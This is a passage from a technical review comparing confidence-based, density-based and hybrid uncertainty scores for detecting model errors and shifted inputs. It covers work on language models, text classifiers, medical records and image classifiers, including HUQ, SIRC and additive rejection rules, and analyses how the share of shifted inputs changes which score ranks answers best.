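| Probability of the whole answer | **0.43** | **0.48** | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid of confidence and distance | 0.42 | 0.47 | **0.50** | **0.48** |

The two distances rank answers little better than chance, except on mathematics. On summarisation and translation, plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.04 with both models, although answer probability was not strong either, at 0.12 and 0.18.

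The pattern held in 2026, when Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked in the bottom five in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. The models were again fairly old, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers advise against using such scores by default without checking them on the dataset in question.

### Measuring distance token by token

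Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tried to rescue the approach. They first confirmed the problem on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B: with one embedding for each answer, distance scores were mostly close to or below zero, except on GSM8K. Their own method works in five steps:

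1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts and keep only the answers that are correct or good enough.
2. At every layer of the network, fit a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of the tokens in those answers.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's distance at each layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten.
5. Use linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, to turn them into an uncertainty score, with the answer's probability as an optional extra input.

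Selecting good answers in the first step raised the PRR of the averaged distances by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). With this selection, the distance measures how much an answer differs from earlier good answers instead of how unfamiliar it is. Since the last step also learns from labelled mistakes, the result is closer to a trained error detector than to a plain density signal.

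In the out-of-domain test, the researchers held out one dataset, trained the method on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset. These are the PRRs for Llama with relative distances and answer probability included in the regression. The hybrid instead uses the 2023 method to combine answer probability with the distance regression.

| Test dataset | Answer probability | Regression, in-domain | Regression, out-of-domain | Hybrid, in-domain | Hybrid, out-of-domain |
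|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

With training data from the same dataset, the regression beats answer probability on four of the five datasets. Without it, the regression falls behind on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The hybrid is more stable, but out of domain it has a clear lead only on SciQ and MMLU. Oddly, it did better on MMLU without training data from MMLU than with it. Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend care when using the method outside its training domains.

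The in-domain tests contain no shifted inputs, and the out-of-domain tests contain only shifted inputs. Recognising a domain could help when a test set mixes the two, but neither kind of test does, so they can't show whether the method would gain from mixed data as the distances of Ren and colleagues did.

### Is the problem the benchmarks or the pretraining?

The mix of inputs in the benchmarks can explain most of density's low scores. Agnimo and colleagues, like Vashurin and colleagues, took their reference examples from the dataset under test and scored each dataset separately, so none of the test inputs were shifted. Without shifted inputs, density was weak even for the specialised summariser and translator of 2022, and broad pretraining can't be the reason in their case.

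One of the 2026 tasks shows how much a density signal depends on its reference examples. The task asks about things that don't exist, and the model should say so. Questions about invented things count as ordinary by this measure because the 1,000 reference examples come from the same task.

Merging the datasets afterwards would not fix this. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of all their tasks by length, Mahalanobis distance had a negative PRR in six of seven groups, as low as −0.48. Each distance was still measured relative to the output's own dataset, whereas the summarisation experiment measured all distances relative to BBC News, so they could separate the datasets.

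Pretraining probably does weaken density signals in another way. A model with broad training data may do just as well on dialogues as on news, in which case recognising the domain doesn't help. The law collection was an early example. A thousand examples from one benchmark are also a poor guide to what a large language model has seen. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that pretraining data is huge and usually not public, and that a model may do badly on parts of it anyway.

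Familiarity still seems to matter when researchers measure it against the pretraining data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often the word sequences in a prompt occur in the model's pretraining corpus. For questions whose answers can't be copied from a passage, prompts with more frequent sequences led to fewer hallucinations on average. This suggests that distance from a small reference set is a poor substitute for distance from the training data, which may still carry information about errors.

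The kind of mistake may also matter. Ren and colleagues suggest that output distance worked well for summaries because bad ones, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from reference summaries. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly explain the opposite result by noting that a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its embedding need not be unusual. A fluent answer with the wrong date is hard for a distance score to detect. As models produce fewer broken outputs, the remaining mistakes will tend to be fluent but wrong answers like this.

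Two other results from 2026 bear on how much information embeddings contain that output probabilities lack. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added a model's hidden states, which density signals also use, to a strong detector that already used the information available from the model's output. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The larger gain on multiple-choice questions fits the token-level results for Llama, where the distance regression without answer probability beat answer probability on MMLU (0.504 to 0.405) but lost to it on trivia questions (0.394 to 0.687).

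*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It treats hallucination detection as a form of shift detection and reports consistently better results than a range of baselines on reasoning tasks, across several model types and sizes. Some shift detectors, such as the energy score, are not density signals, so this result alone does not show that Mahalanobis distance works well. But in the earlier benchmarks, school mathematics was the only kind of question on which plain distance scores did clearly better than chance, so distance may be most useful on reasoning tasks, even without shifted inputs.

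## Which signal wins when most errors are ambiguous in-domain cases?

Models make some errors on familiar inputs whose correct label people dispute, such as a tweet that one annotator marks as hateful and another as merely offensive. A test set full of such cases has no domain shift for a density signal to detect. Confidence should win there, because the model should give similar probabilities to two labels that both fit. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of signal on eight text-classification datasets they chose for their ambiguity. Confidence won on some and density on others, and the amount of shift does not explain which.

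### How HUQ combines the two signals

The researchers designed a hybrid score for such tasks and called it HUQ, for hybrid uncertainty quantification. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity and noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could supply. A confidence signal stands in for the first and a density signal for the second. HUQ turns both into ranks, where a higher rank means more uncertainty, and scores an input as follows:

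1. Compute the input's Mahalanobis distance and its softmax uncertainty (one minus the top probability).
2. If the distance is at most δ_min, treat the input as familiar. Otherwise go to step 5.
3. If a familiar input's softmax uncertainty is at most δ_max, its score is its confidence rank among familiar inputs only.
4. If a familiar input's softmax uncertainty is above δ_max, treat it as ambiguous. Its score is its confidence rank among all inputs.
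5. For an unfamiliar input, the score is (1 − α) × density rank + α × confidence rank, with both ranks taken among all inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 200 of them familiar. A familiar, unambiguous input scores at most 200, so the system answers it early. A familiar but ambiguous input, meaning one above δ_max, scores 940 if it ranks 940th by confidence. If α is 0.5, an unfamiliar input ranked 900th by density and 400th by confidence scores 650, the average of the two ranks. An earlier hybrid used density alone for unfamiliar inputs, but HUQ also uses the confidence rank because a model can still generalise to some inputs far from its training data.

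To choose α, δ_min and δ_max, the researchers set aside 20% of the training set and searched a grid of 165 combinations for the lowest AURC. They repeated this for each of five training runs. The weight α had the largest effect. Because the search uses only training data, it can't adapt to a shift that first appears in the test set.

### Eight datasets and two models

The classifiers were ELECTRA and BERT, each with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Five datasets cover toxic or hateful language, one covers newsgroup topics, and two cover sentiment on a five-point scale. The AURCs in the table are sums, so they are comparable only within a row and model. Bold marks the better of the two single signals.

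| Dataset | ELECTRA: softmax | ELECTRA: Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: HUQ | BERT: softmax | BERT: Mahalanobis | BERT: HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 | **11.8** | 11.3 | 21.8 | **10.4** | 9.7 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 71.0 | **66.2** | 63.7 | 76.4 | **74.5** | 74.3 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112 | **101** | 95 | **73** | 94 | 71 |
| Twitter (hate and offence) | **887** | 913 | 878 | **897** | 933 | 896 |
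| ImplicitHate | **380** | 386 | 386 | 441 | **426** | 416 |
| 20 News Groups (topic) | **433** | 436 | 383 | 343 | **323** | 302 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | **446** | 459 | 434 | 495 | **461** | 465 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | **3,529** | 4,693 | 3,551 | **4,050** | 5,097 | 4,051 |

Twitter is the most direct test of the question because its test set consists of tweets on which annotators strongly disagreed. Confidence won with both models, but its lead of 26 with ELECTRA is about as large as the standard deviation of the density result across the five runs.

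Only Amazon and ParaDetox have a gap well outside that spread with both models. On Amazon, confidence wins easily. Dividing ELECTRA's AURCs by the roughly 29,600 test reviews gives means of 0.119 for confidence and 0.159 for density. If its test error rate was close to its 26% validation error rate, the PRRs are about 0.64 for confidence and 0.47 for density. Density is therefore informative on Amazon, but much less so than confidence. On ParaDetox, density cuts the AURC by more than half.

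The winning signal changes with the model on four of the eight datasets: Jigsaw, ImplicitHate, 20 News Groups and SST-5. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, but they suggest that the choice of test data alone doesn't fully determine which signal wins.

HUQ had a lower AURC than both of its parts on six datasets with each model. Its largest gain with ELECTRA was on 20 News Groups, where it improved on softmax by 12%. Some other gains were too small to matter, such as BERT's gain of less than 0.1% on Twitter. On Amazon, HUQ did no better than softmax.

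The tuned weights suggest why. In the ELECTRA runs that the paper plots, the tuned α was 0.9 on Amazon, which almost ignores density, and mostly 0.3 on Jigsaw. Tuning used only training data, so density must already have been weak within Amazon's training domain.

HUQ adds less than 5% to the computation needed for a prediction, while a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained models, adds 400%. HUQ beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5 with ELECTRA, but on ImplicitHate and Amazon only the ensemble clearly beat softmax.

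### Does a shift between training and test data explain the pattern?

To find out when HUQ helps, the researchers trained a separate logistic regression on ELECTRA's embeddings to tell training items from test items. They took a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a sign of strong shift. They then compared F1 with HUQ's gain over the better of its two parts, using a density signal called DDU instead of Mahalanobis distance. The gain tended to be smaller where F1 was higher, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (the paper prints 0.8 without the minus sign).

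Vazhentsev and colleagues infer that under strong shift most mistakes occur on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that density already handles those inputs well, so a hybrid adds little.

Amazon contradicts this account. It has the highest F1, 0.75, so density should do well there, but density's AURC is a third higher than confidence's. ParaDetox has an F1 of only 0.02, yet density wins there by a wide margin. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suggest that density signals do badly on Twitter and Amazon because most mistakes there come from ambiguity. That explanation fits the AURCs better, but it can't be right if Amazon's mistakes come mainly from shift.

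The F1 scores may not measure shift at all. Suppose a classifier learns nothing and labels every item "test". Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of test items, so its F1 is 0.67 when the two sets are the same size. If test items are in the minority, a classifier that learns nothing will label everything "training", which gives an F1 of 0. The paper doesn't specify which class counts as positive, or whether the classifier used the full datasets or the random samples from the main experiment. If it used the samples and counted test items as positive, the sizes alone predict the published scores closely:

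| Dataset | Training and test items (approximate) | F1 with no information | F1 reported | HUQ's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20,700 and 29,600 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Jigsaw | 16,000 and 16,000 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| ImplicitHate | 2,150 and 2,150 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.02% |
| Twitter | not given | – | 0.35 | 1.9% |
| 20 News Groups | 11,300 and 7,500 | 0 | 0.08 | 7.2% |
| ParaDetox | 7,900 and 3,950 | 0 | 0.02 | 4.6% |
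| ToxiGen | 9,000 and 900 | 0 | 0.00 | 11.0% |
| SST-5 | 8,500 and 1,100 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.9% |

HUQ's gain would then correlate with the relative size of the samples. The Jigsaw and ImplicitHate test sets also seem to come from the same pools of data as their training sets, so there is little reason to expect strong shift in either. The AUROC of the same classifier would have been a better measure, because it is 0.5 whenever the two sets are indistinguishable, regardless of their sizes.

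### Confident mistakes and the distance between classes

If most of these test sets contain little shift, the shifted share can't explain the differences between them. The differences would then come from how well each signal ranks answers within the training domain. The earlier crossover formula assumed that confidence ranks these answers better than density. If density does better on both in-domain and shifted mistakes, and the model gets every shifted input wrong, density wins at every mix.

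On ParaDetox, density's lead may come from very few answers. In a side experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues withheld ELECTRA's least confident answers and counted the mistakes that remained. On average, fewer than eight mistakes were among the most confident 70% of answers. By the AURC weights given earlier, all the other mistakes can account for only about a quarter of softmax's AURC of 27.2, so roughly three quarters must come from those few, which typically sat near the top 7% of the confidence ranking. A density signal that ranks those few lower will win on AURC even if it is no better at ranking the rest. AUROC or AUGRC might therefore show a much smaller gap.

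An overconfident softmax is the most obvious possible cause, since ELECTRA classifies 97% of ParaDetox items correctly and most of its probabilities are probably close to one. Rounding could make this worse, as it did for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

The positions of the classes may also matter. A density signal can detect an ambiguous input that lands in an empty gap between two classes. Suppose two centroids are six standard deviations apart. Along the line that joins them, an input halfway between has a squared distance of 9 from each, while a typical training example has a squared distance of 1 from its own class's centroid. If the centroids are only two standard deviations apart, the halfway input also has a squared distance of 1 and looks ordinary.

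Amazon and SST-5 resemble the second case. In the paper's two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, both change smoothly from very negative to very positive reviews, so an ambiguous review lies in a crowded region, where distance predicts error poorly. This could explain Amazon's result without invoking shift, though nobody seems to have tested it by measuring the gaps between classes.

The choice of density signal also changes the results. With ELECTRA, robust density estimation (RDE) had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance on ParaDetox (9.0), ToxiGen (63.2) and Jigsaw (93). Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute RDE's strength to the separate covariance matrix it fits for each class, which they say helps it identify decision boundaries. But DDU also fits one matrix per class, and it did worse than Mahalanobis distance on the same three datasets, with AURCs of 15.3, 76.3 and 171. RDE's advantage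 may therefore come more from compressing the embeddings and limiting the influence of outliers in the training data.

No variant rescued density where confidence already led clearly. On Amazon, RDE had an AURC of 5,759, even worse than Mahalanobis distance.

### Medical records and HUQ-2

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, revised HUQ and tested it on clinical text. They saw two problems with the original. An ambiguous familiar input could score higher than an unfamiliar one near the boundary between classes, and HUQ mixed ranks from different subsets of the data. HUQ-2 uses a single formula for all inputs. With r_D and r_C for the density and confidence ranks, each divided by the number of reference inputs, it is equivalent to

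U = (1 − α) × r_D² × (1 − r_C/c) + α × r_C² × (1 − r_D/c)

where c is 1, 2 or 3, chosen on validation data. Squaring gives extra weight to an input that is extreme on one signal. With α = 0.5 and c = 2, an input with ranks of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.37, while one with 0.65 on both scores 0.29. A plain average would treat them alike. The formula has an odd property at c = 1: an input that both signals rank as the most uncertain of all gets a score of zero, the lowest possible.

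The three main tasks were predicting from hospital notes whether a patient would die, choosing one of 363 diagnoses for an outpatient visit, and assigning any of the 50 most common diagnosis codes to a hospital stay. The table gives PRRs up to 50% rejection, except in the last row, which uses an F1-based equivalent.

| Task | Softmax | Mahalanobis | RDE | HUQ with Mahalanobis | HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis |
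|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.47** |
| Outpatient diagnosis | **0.40** | −0.06 | 0.17 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| Diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.31 | **0.34** |

The outpatient result resembles Amazon's but is more extreme, with Mahalanobis distance slightly worse than chance and both hybrids only matching softmax. HUQ combined with RDE scored 0.47, better than either of its parts, but this comes from a single trained model. On diagnosis codes, the two single signals perform equally well up to 50% rejection, but density scores higher over the full curve, 0.24 to 0.10.

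At least one PRR in the mortality row must be wrong. The paper reports −0.27 for entropy and 0.38 for softmax, but with two classes, entropy and the top softmax probability rank all inputs identically, so their PRRs should be equal. A reversed sign is a likely cause.

Mahalanobis distance was the best method on two of the five datasets for detecting depression or anxiety, but its PRR was only 0.11 on each, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.17. The datasets contain between 190 and 557 texts each, far too few to rank the methods reliably.

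Vazhentsev and colleagues describe medical coding as highly ambiguous, but they did not measure how many mistakes came from ambiguity and how many from unfamiliar records. Their results therefore show that the best uncertainty signal varies by task, but not that the source of error explains the variation.

### Sentence difficulty in several languages

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, studied classifying sentences as simple or complex, a task with less obvious ambiguity. They trained multilingual BERT on graded texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Texts at the intermediate level B2 belonged to neither class, which removed many borderline cases.

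When the test sentences came from the same collection, density did slightly better than confidence:

| Language | AUROC of softmax | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.75 |

These leads are modest compared with the variation between the five test folds, where standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.12. An isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate an embedding from the others, did at least as well as softmax in all of these languages, reaching 0.73 or 0.74. AUROC is the safest of the paper's measures. The paper's areas under the risk-coverage curve are mostly above 0.8, too high to be an average error rate for a classifier that is right more than 80% of the time.

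The sources of error may explain why density did well here. Khallaf and Sharoff found that the most uncertain mistakes included long sentences with many clauses, dense punctuation, unusual vocabulary and topics missing from the training data. Such sentences are unusual even though they come from the training collection, so a distance measure can detect them. But they looked only at mistakes the uncertainty scores had already flagged, which could make unusual sentences seem more common among the errors than they are.

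The ranking changed when the test sentences came from other sources, namely Catalan and Spanish encyclopedia articles and Spanish news. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.83 to below 0.70. Withholding the sentences with the largest distances sometimes left a worse set of predictions. Softmax also became less reliable, and Monte Carlo dropout confidence held up best.

Density did relatively well on in-domain errors and poorly on shifted inputs, the reverse of the simple rule. But each shifted test contained only shifted inputs, so recognising the domain couldn't help.

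These experiments don't add noise to the data in measured amounts, despite the word "noise" in the paper's subtitle, so they can't show how a rising share of noisy labels would affect the ranking.

### Overlapping emotions

Emotion labels overlap more clearly, since a short message can express both sadness and anger. Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GCUL*, used three collections of short texts and compared several ways to abstain. For two of the collections, they report softmax and Mahalanobis distance at almost the same rejection rate:

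| Collection | Accuracy without abstention | Share withheld | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 11 emotions | 88.7% | about 12% | **96.9%** | 95.7% |
| Dair-AI | 92.6% | about 8% | **97.1%** | 94.0% |

On Kaggle, softmax caught 76% of the mistakes and Mahalanobis distance caught 66%. The difference was much larger on Dair-AI, where softmax caught 64% and Mahalanobis distance 26%. When Mahalanobis distance was used to withhold answers on Dair-AI, accuracy peaked at 94.4% with 16% withheld, then fell to 93.8% with 36% withheld, because the additional answers it withheld were right more often than those it kept.

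The third collection, GoEmotions, has many fine-grained emotion labels, and the classifier was right only 38% of the time. Withholding the most distant 36% of texts raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. The softmax thresholds withheld either nearly all texts or none, so the experiment doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two rankings.

Fan and colleagues found that misclassified texts tended to form a compact cluster in the embeddings, though they did not measure the sources of error directly. Their method clusters the training embeddings, starting one cluster from the median position of the misclassified examples. It then relabels the cluster with the most mixed labels as "uncertain" and retrains the classifier with that extra class. On Kaggle, this gave 98.2% accuracy with 14.4% of texts withheld, practically the same as softmax's 98.1% with 14.6% withheld.

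Embeddings can carry useful information about ambiguous errors even when a standard density signal misses it. Mahalanobis distance, for example, is high for inputs far from every class, whereas many ambiguous texts probably lie between classes that are close together. A score based on nearness to earlier mistakes can identify these texts, but it must be fitted to labelled mistakes.

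## Does a hybrid score remove the dependence on the mix?

A hybrid score can beat both of the signals it combines at many mixes, but no fixed hybrid is best at every mix. Even a system with perfect knowledge of both domains would have to rank some inputs differently when the share of shifted inputs changes.

### The best possible score contains π

Suppose we knew three things about an input x:

- e_in(x), the probability that the model's answer is wrong if x comes from the training domain
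- e_out(x), the same probability if x is shifted
- L(x), the density ratio, or how many times more common inputs like x are among shifted inputs than among in-domain ones

By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is shifted is

q(x) = πL(x) / [πL(x) + 1 − π]

and the risk of answering it is

r(x) = [1 − q(x)] × e_in(x) + q(x) × e_out(x)

Ranking inputs by r(x) gives the lowest possible risk at every coverage, because any other selection of the same size would replace a safer answer with a riskier one. The same ranking has the best AURC, PRR and AUROC. But q(x) contains π, so the best ranking can change with the mix. The two inputs below are invented, and the model is always wrong if they are shifted (e_out = 1):

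| Input | e_in | L | Risk at π = 5% | Risk at π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.36** |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | **0.14** | 0.68 |

Input A looks familiar but hard, while B looks easy but somewhat unfamiliar. B is safer to answer when few inputs are shifted, but when half are shifted, B is probably shifted too, so A is safer. The order switches when 16% of inputs are shifted. If the model got half of such shifted inputs right (e_out = 0.5), the switch would come at 41%.

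The mix matters most for inputs that could plausibly come from either domain. B's probability of being shifted rises from 10% to 67% between the two mixes, while the probability for an input with L = 10,000 is above 99.8% in both. A hybrid with a good density signal should therefore depend less on the mix for far shifts than for near ones.

### Published rules with and without π

When e_out = 1, the rule "answer if the risk is at most t" is equivalent to answering if

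e_in(x) + (1 − t) × π/(1 − π) × L(x) ≤ t

This is a weighted sum of a confidence term and a density term. The weight on density grows with the share of shifted inputs and falls as the tolerated risk t rises. A sum with one fixed weight is therefore tuned to one value of t, even if the mix never changes, whereas ranking by r(x) is correct for every t.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best rule has this form when the user assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and abstention. Their weight is π/(1 − π) times the extra loss from answering a shifted input rather than abstaining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and any abstention has a loss of t, that extra loss is 1 − t, which gives the formula above.

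*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar sum for a user who limits the fraction of all inputs that the system withholds. This limit makes the sum depend on π, because the number of inputs the system needs to withhold depends on how many are shifted.

Yet one version of the theory has no π in it. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to answer at least a fraction c of in-domain inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise

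(1 − α) × (error rate among in-domain answers given) + α × (fraction of shifted inputs answered)

The best score is then e_in(x) + [αc/(1 − α)] × L(x). Franc and colleagues see it as an advantage that this score doesn't depend on π, the shifted share, which is usually unknown and often changes over time.

But the user has to choose α, and for many users the right choice depends on π. A user who wants the fewest wrong answers overall should set αc/(1 − α) equal to π/(1 − π). With c = 90%, α should be about 0.06 when 5% of inputs are shifted and 0.53 when half are. Franc and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their main experiments, which is the right choice for this user when 47% of inputs are shifted. With α = 0.5, input A scores 0.39 and input B scores 1.85, so the system would answer A first at every mix, although B has less than half of A's risk when 5% of inputs are shifted.

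A fixed α is appropriate when the requirements are fixed rates, such as answering 90% of in-domain inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones. The share of answers withheld still varies with the mix, which matters if people have to check them. A system that meets both limits exactly withholds answers on 13.5% of its inputs when 5% are shifted and on 45% when half are.

In a synthetic test in the 2023 paper, the best weighted sum of e_in and L did better than either signal alone. The researchers chose the distributions, so they could compute both signals exactly. They required the system to answer at least 70% of in-domain inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones. Ranking by L alone, the best possible shift detector, gave an error rate of 15.7% on the in-domain answers, compared with 13.3% for the best weighted sum. Ranking by e_in alone could not meet both limits.

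All three papers treat every answer to a shifted input as a mistake. In question answering, the model gets some shifted questions right, so their weights would overstate the importance of density. If the error rate on shifted inputs is e_out, the factor (1 − t) in the first formula becomes (e_out − t). When the error rate on some kind of shifted input is below the tolerated risk t, as it was for the translation model on legal text, the factor is negative and unfamiliarity becomes a reason to answer.

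### How SIRC protects the confidence ranking

In practice, nobody has the true density ratio. SIRC, the hybrid that Xia and Bouganis designed for image classifiers, uses a rougher familiarity score S₂, which is higher for familiar inputs. One choice is the negative of the residual that ViM uses. With the top softmax probability p as the confidence signal, the uncertainty is

U = (1 − p) × [1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))]

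Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the in-domain mean of S₂, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. If an input's familiarity is z standard deviations below the mean, the bracket becomes 1 + exp(z − 3):

| z | Multiplier | U when p = 0.9 | U when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 8.39 | 0.84 | 3.36 |

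Most in-domain inputs lie in the first two rows or have a negative z. Their multipliers are between 1 and about 1.14, so the hybrid ranks them almost exactly as softmax does. Density dominates the score only far from the training data. For example, an input with p = 0.9 that is five standard deviations out has twice the uncertainty of a typical input with p = 0.6.

On all three network architectures that Xia and Bouganis trained, SIRC was less than 0.2 AUROC points worse than its confidence signal at separating in-domain errors from correct in-domain predictions. ViM was nearly ten points worse on ResNet-50. With softmax and the residual, SIRC also gained an average of 1.56 points at separating shifted images from correctly classified in-domain ones.

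From these figures, the crossover formula for shifted inputs that are always wrong gives the share at which SIRC overtakes softmax:

π* = (0.1901 × 0.2) / (0.1901 × 0.2 + 1.56) = 2.4%

This is an upper limit because the in-domain loss was below 0.2. The corresponding figure for ViM was 58%. The calculation agrees with Xia and Bouganis's sweep, in which the best version of SIRC did worse than softmax only when in-domain mistakes made up nearly all of the risk.

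This version of SIRC never overtakes softmax on three of the sets of shifted images included in the average: the near-ImageNet classes, iNaturalist and the colonoscopy frames. But it trails by at most 0.23 points on these sets, while ViM trails by up to 6.69. Choosing SIRC over softmax is therefore fairly safe when the mix is unknown.

Choosing between SIRC and another hybrid still depends on the mix. According to the same formula, applied to the published AUROCs, ViM overtakes SIRC at a shifted share of about 30% on ImageNet-O, 43% on textures and 53% on random noise. SIRC's conservative design makes it less accurate when such images are common.

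### A product or a sum?

Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the best rule adds them, so SIRC can't be optimal in general. The difference matters most for confident mistakes. If the classifier gives an unfamiliar image a top probability of exactly one, SIRC assigns it zero uncertainty however unfamiliar it is, but a sum could still reject it.

Xia and Bouganis argued against a sum because it loses too much of softmax's ability to find in-domain mistakes. This is compatible with the proof for the sum, which requires the true density ratio. That ratio is small for most familiar inputs and hardly changes their order. But a residual or a feature norm varies a lot among familiar inputs, for reasons that have little to do with mistakes, and a sum adds all of that variation to the ranking.

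Experiments support both sides. Narasimhan and colleagues tested their additive rule with existing scores on ImageNet, with eight sets of shifted images making up half of the test data. With the residual, the sum beat softmax and SIRC on five sets but lost to softmax on the other three. With the feature norm, it lost to softmax on all eight. SIRC was never far behind softmax with either score. In the 2024 experiments, SIRC sometimes beat the sum when both used existing shift detectors. The sum was clearly better on all five shifted sets when both used a density ratio learned from a sample that included shifted images.

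### One hybrid at three mixes

Narasimhan and colleagues also varied the share of shifted images in the test set, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the area under a risk-coverage curve on which an accepted shifted image counts three times as much as an in-domain mistake. Lower is better. The detector was trained partly on images from a separate outlier collection and, according to the researchers, abstains based only on its estimated density ratio. The hybrid is the additive rule with softmax and the feature norm, and needs no shifted images for training.

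| Shifted images | Shifted share | Softmax | Shift detector | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25% | 0.171 | 0.182 | **0.127** |
| House numbers | 50% | 0.318 | 0.294 | **0.223** |
| House numbers | 75% | 0.501 | 0.467 | **0.395** |
| Places (scenes) | 25% | 0.186 | 0.200 | **0.164** |
| Places (scenes) | 50% | 0.337 | 0.325 | **0.286** |
| Places (scenes) | 75% | 0.518 | 0.498 | **0.457** |

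The hybrid beats both softmax and the detector at every mix, while softmax beats the detector at the 25% mix and loses to it at 50% and 75%. Where softmax and the detector cross over is uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap at the 50% mix. At that mix, the hybrid's lead over both signals is well outside the intervals on house numbers, but on Places its interval slightly overlaps the detector's.

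Part of the hybrid's lead may come from the evaluation's threefold penalty, which the hybrid's formula includes but softmax cannot take into account. The penalty also favours density, as a higher shifted share would, so crossovers should come at a lower shifted share than in a test that counts all mistakes equally.

The wrong density signal can make a hybrid worse than softmax at every mix. When the additive rule used the residual instead of the feature norm, it scored 0.248 on textures at a share of 25%, against 0.192 for softmax. At 75%, it scored 0.645 against 0.532.

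### Weights fitted on the test mix

A hybrid can also contain an assumption about the mix that its formula doesn't show. The clearest example is a weight chosen on a sample of the mixed test data. The weight suits that sample's share of shifted inputs, so the hybrid has information that a single signal lacks. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had this advantage in their sweep because they retrained it for each share.

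The 2024 experiments show how large the advantage can be. Franc and colleagues tested two hybrids on ImageNet, each combining softmax with a density ratio learned from known shifted images. They tested one version of each hybrid with settings fixed in advance by a formula, and another with the settings that gave the lowest risk on the test set. They present the second version as an upper bound that nobody could use in practice. The figures below are averages over five sets of shifted images of the area under a curve of the α-weighted risk, in percent, so lower is better.

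| Score | Settings fixed in advance | Settings tuned on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 12.7 | – |
| SIRC | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Weighted sum | 6.1 | 5.3 |

SIRC appears to halve softmax's figure when tuned on the test data, but more than half of that improvement comes from the tuning. The sum gains less from tuning because its formula already sets a suitable weight for the α used in the evaluation.

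The metrics in the 2023 paper have a related problem. They allow a hybrid a different weight at every point of a curve and use the same sample to choose the weights and measure the result, so a hybrid can't do worse than either of its parts. With CIFAR-10 as the training domain and CIFAR-100 as the shift, the hybrid of softmax and KNN matched KNN's AUROC for detecting shift (0.896) and softmax's result on a measure of in-domain accuracy (0.977). These figures don't show that a single weight can achieve both.

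The remedy is to choose the weight on separate data with a stated share of shifted inputs, freeze it, and test it at other shares. Keeping the hybrid's two parts separate is even better, because an operator can then recompute the weight when π changes without retraining. Otherwise, a hybrid fitted to an even mix would answer A and withhold B in a deployment where only 5% of inputs are shifted and A is twice as likely as B to be wrong.

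### Weights tuned on in-domain data only

Tuning a hybrid score on in-domain data amounts to assuming that π is zero, because the data contains no shifted inputs. At that mix, the density term drops out of the ideal score, so a tuned hybrid uses its density signal only as far as it helps to find in-domain mistakes. This happened with HUQ on Amazon reviews, where tuning gave density almost no weight. SIRC avoids this because it takes only the mean and spread of S₂ from in-domain data and doesn't choose its settings to minimise in-domain errors, but its balance between the two signals is still a fixed guess.

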